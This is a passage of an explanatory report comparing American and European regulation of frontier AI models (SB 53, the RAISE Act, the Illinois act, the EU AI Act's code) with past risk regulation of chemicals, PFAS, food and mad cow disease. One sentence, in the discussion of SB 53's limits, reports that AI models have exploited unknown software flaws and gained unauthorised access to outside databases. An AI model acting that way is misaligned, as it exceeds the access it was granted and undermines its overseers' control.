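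This protection doesn't cover contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill, or a sales manager who happens to hear about the finding. A general California whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that the company has broken SB 53. But if the company has followed its weak framework, they may have no violation to report.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began and a way to shut a model down completely. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the range of models covered. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counts liability for developers among the bill's most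 controversial provisions.

SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The company with the nerve-agent problem would have had to meet that standard even if its own policy required less.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, he was concerned that it was too broad and not appropriately risk-based. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The EU's list of high-risk uses is based on similar thinking. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not consider those things either. He probably signed it more because of its lighter duties than because of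 any change in what triggers the law.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on particular bills but offered principles based on "trust but verify". According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These became the main parts of SB 53.

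Legislators then narrowed the new bill to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

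### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through a similar process. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026 (IAPP, *The new frontier*). The final law uses California's revenue threshold and has much lower penalties than the original. The original would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

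New York's law still differs from California's in two notable ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rulemaking power could matter more than the deadline if the office specifies details that California leaves to companies.

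Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires an annual independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this as its main advance on the other two states' laws. The act passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
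| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

An auditor could discover that the company had released its model without the expert review it had promised. In California, that might become known only through a whistleblower. But according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own framework. A company that had promised very little could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

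John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Developers still don't make every release decision alone, because the state laws don't bind the federal government. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

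### The EU's rules for systemic-risk models

The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of the American one. It is also more flexible, because a model that crosses it is only presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that define the category. A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the European Commission can add a model that used less computing power.

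The Act's definition of systemic risk is much wider than California's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and have a "significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through products and services that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

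Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others must show this another way.

The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. A company could therefore have to consider whether its model would spread the same bias through thousands of hiring products, but it has considerable discretion over whether such a risk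 counts as systemic.

Under the Code, the company with the nerve-agent problem would have to set criteria for acceptable risk, compare its test results with them and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It could not release the model while the risk was unacceptable under those criteria. The company still writes the criteria, as it would in California, but the Commission can challenge its judgement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and, if necessary, require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so this company could be fined up to $60 million.

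The EU's reporting duty is broader than California's too. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident even if nobody is killed or injured. The Code sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the EU duty also has "key limitations", even though OpenAI reported one widely discussed case to the AI Office.

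### Should companies set their own standards?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind this design. Governments have little evidence to go on. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose their reasoning so that the state can check their claims.

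This approach also places no burden on most businesses. A hospital that uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53, and neither does a small company that builds an app on someone else's model. Most of the large developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 turns practices that major companies already claim to follow into legal requirements, which puts competitors on a more equal footing. The law also lets the attorney general take action when a company breaks its commitments.

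Every developer covered by SB 53 must make safety promises, but a cautious one can still lose customers to a rival that promises less. The law may even discourage detailed promises, since a company can be fined for breaking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no law or current proposal requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The group's earlier paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

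The best evidence on the quality of these promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent.

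The weaknesses they found matter a great deal for a law that enforces a company's own words. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used terms such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Some measured their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. None committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

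These scores don't show how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly, and one that ignored its promises could score well. They credited a company for having a process without judging whether it was any good. They also deliberately set a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of experience. All of them worked at SaferAI, a group that had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Most of the frameworks were voluntary documents from before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues did not score, for example, the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025.

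In a second calculation, Stelling and colleagues compared the companies with each other, which avoids some of these problems. An imaginary company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. The typical company had no senior executive clearly in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 did not mention internal audit.

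Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so the evidence dilemma is a weak reason for leaving these steps to companies. It is a better reason for not setting a numerical limit on a model's dangerous abilities, since the methods for measuring those abilities are still developing. SB 53 gives companies the same freedom in both cases.

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer must report such an event to California only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic damage, or involves the specific kind of deception that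 SB 53 describes.

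## Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

The EU's extra duties for AI models apply to smaller models than California's law does, and they cover more kinds of harm. A popular explanation for such differences is that Europeans regulate a danger before anyone has proved it, while Americans wait for evidence. Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, drew much the same contrast in 1999, saying that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proved any risk, whereas Europeans would not authorise it "if there is a chance of risk".

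Wiener quotes Lamy and disagrees with him, but describes why this view became popular. The EU's treaties require its environmental policy to rest on the precautionary principle. The United States never adopted the principle for risk regulation in general, and in a 1980 case about benzene, its Supreme Court ruled that the federal workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could regulate. The EU and the United States later quarrelled over hormones in beef, genetically modified food and climate change, and each time the EU wanted the stricter rule.

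### Vogel's reversal thesis

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the United States usually regulated more strictly than Europe from the 1960s until Europe overtook it. Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, dated the turning point to the mid-1980s. His 2012 book, *The Politics of Precaution*, moved it to about 1990.

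Vogel gives many examples of early American strictness. Congress tightened the approval process for new drugs in 1962, and over the decade companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States. American law required catalytic converters on new cars almost two decades before European law did. Vogel also cites a 1983 comparison of liquefied gas terminals, where a major accident is unlikely but could be devastating. California's criteria would have ruled out a site that Britain had approved in Scotland, while the British criteria would have allowed a terminal in Los Angeles harbour. He says that since 1990 the EU has more often had the stricter rules, for example on genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and greenhouse gases.

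Vogel summarises his explanation in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He points to public alarm, which became louder and more frequent in Europe while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. He also points to political will. Republicans and Democrats often supported stricter regulation together until about 1990, when they split. In Europe, centre-right politicians often continued to support it, and EU leaders tied higher standards to the growth of the single market.

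The last part of the explanation concerns rules of evidence. A regulator can restrict something harmless (a false positive) or allow something harmful (a false negative). In the United States, critics argued that many earlier rules had been needlessly strict, and courts and agencies increasingly demanded a formal risk assessment before a new rule, which guards against false positives. European governments, after several recent failures that people blamed on weak rules, used the precautionary principle to avoid more false negatives.

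### A random sample of 100 risks

Anyone who wants to show that Europe or the United States is stricter can find examples. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing risks at random. They collected every list of environmental, health and safety risks they could find in English-language publications since 1970, for a total of 11,992 entries from 252 sources. After merging duplicates and dropping entries about other regions, they had 2,878 different risks, ranging from nuclear power to police work, and drew 100 of them.

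Two of the researchers then independently scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004 and settled their differences by discussion. A risk scored +1 for a year in which European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They looked at US states and the federal government, and at European national governments and the EU. Because they scored year by year, a side that regulated first kept the advantage in the scoring until the other caught up. They also gave each score a confidence weight from 0 to 3.

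Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the risks is a solvent in paint stripper. The United States restricts it in 1978, while Europe adopts an equally strict rule in 1988 and bans the solvent in 1998. The researchers have little information about European national rules in the earlier period, so they have low confidence that the United States was stricter then.

| Years | Rules on the solvent | Score per year | Confidence |
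|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1977 | None on either side | 0 | 3 |
| 1978–1987 | American only | −1 | 1 |
| 1988–1997 | Equally strict | 0 | 3 |
| 1998–2004 | European ban, American restriction | +1 | 3 |

Without the weights, ten years of −1 and seven years of +1 give an average of −3/35, or about −0.09, which makes the United States slightly stricter. With them, each American point counts for only a third, and the average becomes about +0.10, which makes Europe slightly stricter.

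Something similar happened in the actual study. The average over all risks and years was −0.02 without weights and 0.04 with them, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved towards Europe by 0.12 unweighted or 0.06 weighted. The average would move by 0.06 if three of 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and the rest didn't change.

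| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no rules on either side. Some of these risks may be unregulated, but scoring missing information as a tie makes the two sides look more alike than they may have been. Of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe, only five reversed completely, with the United States stricter at the start and Europe stricter at the end. One reversed completely in the other direction.

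Even the small shift towards Europe could be partly an artefact. Recent rules are easier to find online than rules from the 1970s, and an American team may have found old American rules more easily than old European ones. That would make the United States look stricter in the early years than it was. The two scorers also differed by about 0.10 on average, which is more than the weighted shift. But both sets of scores showed little change until about 1990 and then a slow drift towards Europe, so the direction of the change seems more reliable than its size.

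### What the scores cannot show

Hammitt and colleagues used the date a government enacted a rule and did not check whether anyone obeyed it. A government that passes strict laws and ignores them would score as well as one that enforces them. On this measure, the Australian jobseekers who lost their income support unlawfully would have looked well protected.

The scores also treat a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one, and sometimes it is unclear which of two rules is stricter. For example, the EU set a lower limit on ozone in the air than the United States but allowed 26 breaches a year, while the United States allowed one. Which rule is stricter depends on how ozone levels vary over the year.

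For AI, the bigger problem is that the comparison counts every risk equally. If Europe were stricter about a danger that could kill a million people and the United States were stricter about one that causes minor injuries, the two would cancel out. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not detect whether one side was systematically more careful about large risks. The sample included only three risks in the category of war, security and terrorism and one in the category of global risks. The scores for these four risks leaned towards greater precaution in Europe, but four are far too few to show which side is more careful about catastrophes.

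The study is even less informative about violations of rights, because all but two of the 100 risks threaten health, safety or the natural environment.

It also measures strictness better than it measures precaution, which depends on how much proof was available at the time. Hammitt and colleagues recorded which side acted first but not when evidence of each danger appeared. A strict rule against a hazard scientists had understood for decades could therefore score the same as one against a hazard they had only begun to suspect.

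### Famous cases or a random sample?

In 2011 Wiener, Hammitt and two European co-editors published the 100-risk study alongside a dozen case studies in the book *The Reality of Precaution*. A summary for the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank, describes the book's finding as an "occasional and selective" use of precaution that varies by risk, place and time (Fabry and Garbasso 2014). Vogel's book, published in 2012, reached a very different conclusion.

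The two books agree on most of the individual cases they both examined. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, a reply to Vogel and to reviewers of the books, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out that both find Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. Both also find that Europe and the United States converged on drug approval. The exception is mad cow disease, on which Wiener and colleagues think the United States was stricter, especially about blood donations.

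Scholars mainly disagree about how far one can generalise from such cases. The elephants in the title come from the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of the animal and decide that it resembles a snake or a tree trunk. Similarly, Europe looks more cautious to a scholar who studies hormones and genetically modified crops, while the United States looks more cautious to one who studies tobacco, fine-particle pollution and terrorism.

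Vogel answered that he had only meant to describe important risks caused by business. In a preliminary test of this restriction, Wiener and colleagues judged that business caused at least 80 of their 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five complete reversals were among the 80, so excluding the other risks raised the share of reversals only from 5 to 6 percent. They also consider the restriction arbitrary. Vogel left out mad cow disease in donated blood because business had not caused it, even though hospitals and blood banks are businesses.

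But the 5 percent figure is too harsh a test of Vogel's thesis, because it counts only the risks on which Europe and the United States changed places. Another 16 risks moved part of the way towards Europe, which gives some support to his broader claim that European rules have become more likely to be the stricter ones. A fairer test compares the 21 risks that moved towards Europe with the 14 that moved towards the United States, and it suggests a modest shift with many exceptions.

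Vogel also suspects that the shift would look larger if the sample gave more weight to the most important risks, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Wiener and colleagues reply that tobacco and fine particles arguably do more damage to health than any other risk in either book, and that the United States has been stricter on both since 1990. They concede that Europe has been stricter on climate change, but find it "highly implausible" that the few risks behind the net shift could outweigh all the others.

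This seems too confident, because some risks are thousands of times larger than others and a few could easily dominate a weighted average. But Vogel has not calculated a weighted average either, and he had no way to check how typical his chosen cases were. The random sample is better evidence of how often each side is stricter. The largest risks need to be examined individually.

### Why does each side worry about different risks?

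Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five kinds of explanation for the pattern and concluded that none fully accounts for it. One is that each government responds to the dangers it actually faces. This fits badly with mad cow disease, because Britain had by far the largest outbreak but the United States had the stricter rules on blood.

Differences in risk perception explain individual cases better than they explain a general pattern, since a scandal can frighten the public into demanding new rules. If Europeans were generally more fearful than Americans, their governments should have been stricter about tobacco too.

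Legal systems are another possible explanation. The Regulatory Review's *The History of Precaution* (2013) describes a debate over whether distinct American and European regulatory traditions account for the transatlantic disputes. Both books reject the idea that old legal traditions determine modern rules, because the rules have changed much faster than the traditions.

Vogel's point about rules of evidence is a more flexible legal explanation, but Wiener and colleagues object that the dates are wrong. Presidents Carter and Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules at least a decade before the supposed turning point in 1990. The EU adopted a similar procedure from 2001, when Vogel's account implies it should have been moving away from such methods. The 100-risk study also counts against the explanation, because its unweighted scores show the United States becoming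 relatively stricter during the 1980s, just after the benzene ruling. Vogel could still answer that American courts and agencies applied these tests more rigidly over time.

Trade protection would explain strict rules that mainly hurt foreign companies. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef burdened American exporters, and the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization. A related explanation, the influence of domestic producers, fits the early rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In the 1970s, Norway and Sweden were the only European countries to ban CFCs from spray cans, and neither produced them. But governments also impose strict rules on their own successful industries. Vogel cites a West German study in which the United States was the leading producer of new drugs but ranked ninth of twelve countries in making them available first.

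Party politics fits the timing best. Both parties supported environmental bills in Congress until about 1990, after which Republicans increasingly voted against them. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that this may have slowed the passage of new American laws. But party politics does not explain why the United States was still stricter than Europe on fine particles and tobacco.

Wiener and colleagues conclude that the causes are mostly specific to each risk: a particular crisis, the public's reaction to it, and the institutions that happened to be responsible. This explanation fits the evidence better than any single theory does. But because it depends on the circumstances of each case, we can't use it to predict which AI harms Brussels or Washington will neglect.

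### Borrowed rules

Wiener argues that Europe and the United States disagree more about which risks deserve precautions than about whether to take them. They also copy each other's legal tools, which he calls "hybridization". The United States required environmental impact assessments in 1969, and Europe followed in 1985. The EU later followed American practice again when it adopted economic assessments for new rules. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is distantly related to these procedures.

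Regulatory ideas have also spread from Europe to the United States. According to Vogel, when federal regulation stalled, many American states, above all California, adopted rules influenced by the EU's. Many global companies also decided to follow European standards for all their products, including those sold in the United States. Where a law was passed may therefore not show where its ideas came from.

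### Evidence since 2004

Nobody seems to have extended the 100 scores beyond 2004, so they predate the GDPR, the AI Act and the American frontier laws. Wiener's long list of selected publications (2026) includes no update, though it does include a forthcoming paper on adaptive regulation "from Climate to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks).

Later work mainly adds case studies and comparisons. *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), by Wiener, Petersen and colleagues, again finds a mixed pattern. In one case, American and European rules guard against different risks from the same food. The United States lets producers wash chicken in chlorine to reduce salmonella, while the EU restricts this washing and requires producers to detect salmonella at source. A comparison of environmental rules in the United States and China found "selective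 variations, not sharp contrasts", according to The Regulatory Review's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*.

A larger project could eventually answer the question about importance. In *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*, Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues plan to study a representative sample of risks in the United States, Europe and China. They have run pilot studies and begun to rank risks by size and by how much effort governments put into regulating them. With those rankings, researchers could check whether a government that is strict about many small dangers is also strict about the few large ones.

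## What did each side catch and miss in chemicals, food and climate?

Famous disputes can show how a legal system handled a particular harm, including what prompted the rules, who had to prove what, and how long it took. Chemicals, food and climate all have records long enough to trace harms this way. But such disputes are a poor guide to how often Europe or the United States is stricter.

### Chemicals and the duty to supply data

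Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without review. To make a company test one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that it reached people or the environment in large amounts. Showing a risk often required the test results EPA was trying to get. For a new chemical, a company notified EPA and could start production after 90 days unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. EPA estimated that only about 15 percent of these notices contained health or safety tests.

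Restricting a chemical was harder still, because EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a mineral whose fibres cause cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban, partly because EPA had not properly examined milder options. In its first 40 years under TSCA, the agency restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

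The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007, is based on the rule "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information about its properties. The required tests increase with the tonnage. Older chemicals got extra time but no permanent exemption, and companies had to register them in three waves that ended in 2018. By then the agency held files on more than 20,000 substances.

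REACH shifts the burden of proof less than its slogan suggests. By the start of 2026 the EU had identified about 250 substances "of very high concern", but only 59 entries were on its authorisation list, which makes companies apply for permission and justify each continued use. To restrict other substances, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. Companies also write their own registration files, and in 2018 German government scientists reported that about a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* concludes that both systems still have missing data, uncertain risk assessments and weak incentives to replace hazardous chemicals.

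### The American reform of 2016

In 2016 Congress rewrote TSCA with support from both parties. EPA must now make a formal finding on each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. For existing chemicals, it must choose which to review first, evaluate each of those within about three years and, if it finds an unreasonable risk, issue a final rule within another two. It can order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule.

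Results have been slow. According to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, EPA scoped its first ten evaluations on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. It typically finished reviews of new chemicals within the legal 90 days less than 10 percent of the time. EPA mainly blamed a lack of staff. More than 86,000 chemicals were on the public list, about 42,000 of them in active use, and most had never been evaluated. The 1976 law let old chemicals escape review by design, whereas the missed deadlines are a failure to carry out a better law.

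Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, shows that little was settled after ten years. EPA had issued final rules on five of the first ten chemicals, but all five rules were in litigation, and the agency was reconsidering parts of at least three. A court-approved settlement required EPA to complete eleven more evaluations during 2026, and it had finished one by the end of June.

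Methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, shows what the burden of proof means in practice. Its fumes killed more than 80 Americans between 1980 and 2018. The EU removed it from paint strippers for consumers and most professionals between 2010 and 2012. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), EPA banned consumer paint strippers containing it in 2019 and prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 known uses in 2024. For the remaining uses, EPA cut the permitted average concentration over an eight-hour shift from the 25 parts per million allowed under existing workplace rules to 2.

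In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down both the 2024 rule and the finding of risk behind it. The court objected that EPA had judged the chemical as a whole instead of one use at a time, and had assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, notes that TSCA requires "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most American agencies face. But the case was an imperfect test of the law, because EPA, under a new administration, had stopped defending two of its own positions before the hearing, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The ruling also did not show that the solvent is harmless. EPA's 2020 evaluation, from President Trump's first term, had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate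 Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*.

Four months earlier, in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026), another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had faulted EPA for doing too little. It sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE, in which EPA had declined to control the chemical in sewage sludge, wastewater, waste disposal and recyclable articles. A special section of TSCA covers certain toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things. Under that section, Beveridge & Diamond explain, EPA cannot cite low exposure as a reason not to regulate. Both courts demanded substantial evidence from EPA, one for restricting the solvent and the other for leaving the flame retardant alone, so the same law can require EPA to justify either regulating or not regulating.

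TSCA could become weaker or stronger. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), EPA has proposed leaving some uses and exposures out of its evaluations. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that EPA also missed a deadline, which has left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. Committees in both chambers of Congress drafted changes to the law in 2026, and SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it. Any rewrite will probably have to pass a Congress that Democrats control after the November elections, which Aidala's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) describes. In Europe, the Commission promised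 in 2020 to revise REACH but missed its target of proposing a revision by the end of 2025.

### How both systems missed PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are thousands of synthetic compounds that manufacturers use in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They barely break down, and nearly everyone in Europe and the United States now has some in their blood. Each exposure is tiny, and a person with kidney cancer can rarely show which product or factory contributed to the disease.

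The two best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, were among the chemicals that TSCA left on the market in 1976. The law did require companies to report evidence of substantial risk. EPA later accused DuPont, which used PFOA to make Teflon, of withholding what it had known since 1981, including that the chemical could pass from a pregnant worker to her foetus. DuPont settled for $16.5 million in 2005.

Much of the evidence came to light because a West Virginia cattle farmer sued the company. The settlement of a later case paid for a study of about 69,000 people, which found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Wiener (2003), in *Convergence, Divergence, and Complexity in US and European Risk Regulation*, describes American liability law as a backstop for when preventive regulation misses a new risk. Liability law served that purpose here, but only after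 about half a century of production.

REACH was also slow to catch PFAS. It exempts polymers, including many fluorinated plastics, from registration. Its standard criteria for very high concern cover chemicals that both persist and build up in organisms, and the usual test for build-up was designed around fish. Some newer PFAS build up less but spread easily through water. The authorities also assessed most PFAS separately or in small groups, so a manufacturer could replace a restricted compound with a closely related one. In 2013, six years after REACH took effect, Italian authorities learned that PFAS from a factory in the Veneto region had contaminated the water in an area with more than 300,000 residents.

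A dispute over plastic containers shows how a trigger can miss a harm. EPA found PFAS in a pesticide and traced them to containers that Inhance Technologies had treated with fluorine. The agency used its power over any "significant new use" of a chemical to order the company to stop making PFAS this way. Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* explains that the Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders in March 2024 and rejected EPA's argument that a use counts as new if the agency had not known about it. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?*, the company had not told EPA about its process when the agency asked for comments in 2015 and 2021. This part of the law did not cover the practice because it was old, even though EPA had never reviewed it.

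Both sides are now acting, mostly on contamination that already exists. Since January 2026, the EU has limited the sum of 20 PFAS in drinking water to 100 nanograms per litre. The American limits, set in 2024, are only 4 nanograms per litre each for PFOA and PFOS, but EPA has said it will give water companies until 2031 to meet them and will drop its limits on several other PFAS. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld EPA's decision to list PFOA and PFOS under the law that makes polluters pay for clean-ups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*.

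Regulation still doesn't reach most of the wider PFAS family. Five European countries jointly proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS in 2023, but their proposal has not become law. In the United States, a 2023 rule would require manufacturers to report which PFAS they have made. EPA again postponed the start of reporting in April 2026, to January 2027 at the latest, and proposed new exemptions. Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, reports that only one Republican senator supported a Democratic attempt to stop the delay. Regulators need manufacturers' reports because they cannot measure most PFAS directly. A 2022 GAO report, cited by the National Law Review, found that available technology could detect and quantify only about 50.

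### Hormones and genetically modified crops

Europe's ban on beef hormones began with a scandal over a different hormone. In the 1970s some veal producers illegally used diethylstilbestrol (DES), and people suspected it of causing hormonal irregularities in European adolescents. Veal sales collapsed. The European Community restricted hormones for fattening animals in 1981 and asked scientists about five others that farmers were using. As Wiener and Rogers recount, the scientists found that three posed no health risk but had no data on the other two. Later studies found no significant risk from those either. European ministers banned all five anyway in 1985, and the agriculture commissioner, Frans Andriessen, said that scientific advice was important "but it is not decisive".

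High doses of these hormones cause cancer in animals, and the argument was about whether traces in meat could harm people, whose bodies produce three of the hormones naturally. The United States and Canada took the ban to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against it in 1997 and again on appeal in 1998 because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and put up with American and Canadian tariffs. A 2009 deal left the ban in place but limited the American tariffs in return for the EU importing more beef raised without the hormones.

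For genetically modified crops, the United States and the EU differed mainly in what triggered regulation. The United States has no federal statute on genetic modification and regulates the resulting products under existing laws. Since 1992 its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has presumed that food from a modified plant is safe unless it differs significantly from ordinary food. In the EU, using the technique itself triggers a safety assessment and a vote on authorisation, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation even of an authorised crop. According to *Transatlantic patterns*, modified varieties covered about 90 percent of American maize, cotton and soy fields by 2014, while the EU had approved only one maize variety for cultivation.

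The United States, Canada and Argentina won a WTO case over these crops in 2006. The panel found that the EU had stopped approving them between 1999 and 2003, which caused undue delay, and that bans in six member states lacked proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Ten years later the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide spraying, while herbicide-resistant crops had increased herbicide spraying. A rule that treats all modified crops as one risk is too crude to reflect this difference, and assessing only the finished food would miss the changes in spraying.

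Trans fats attracted much less transatlantic attention than hormones in beef, though they were probably far more dangerous. *Transatlantic patterns* cites estimates of up to about 100,000 deaths a year from trans fats in the United States. Denmark limited them in 2003. The FDA made companies label them from 2006 and decided in 2015 to remove their main source from food. An EU-wide limit did not apply until 2021.

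### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British farmers spread it by using cattle feed that contained the remains of infected animals. Vets identified the first cases in the mid-1980s and were diagnosing 1,000 new ones a week at the peak in January 1993.

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
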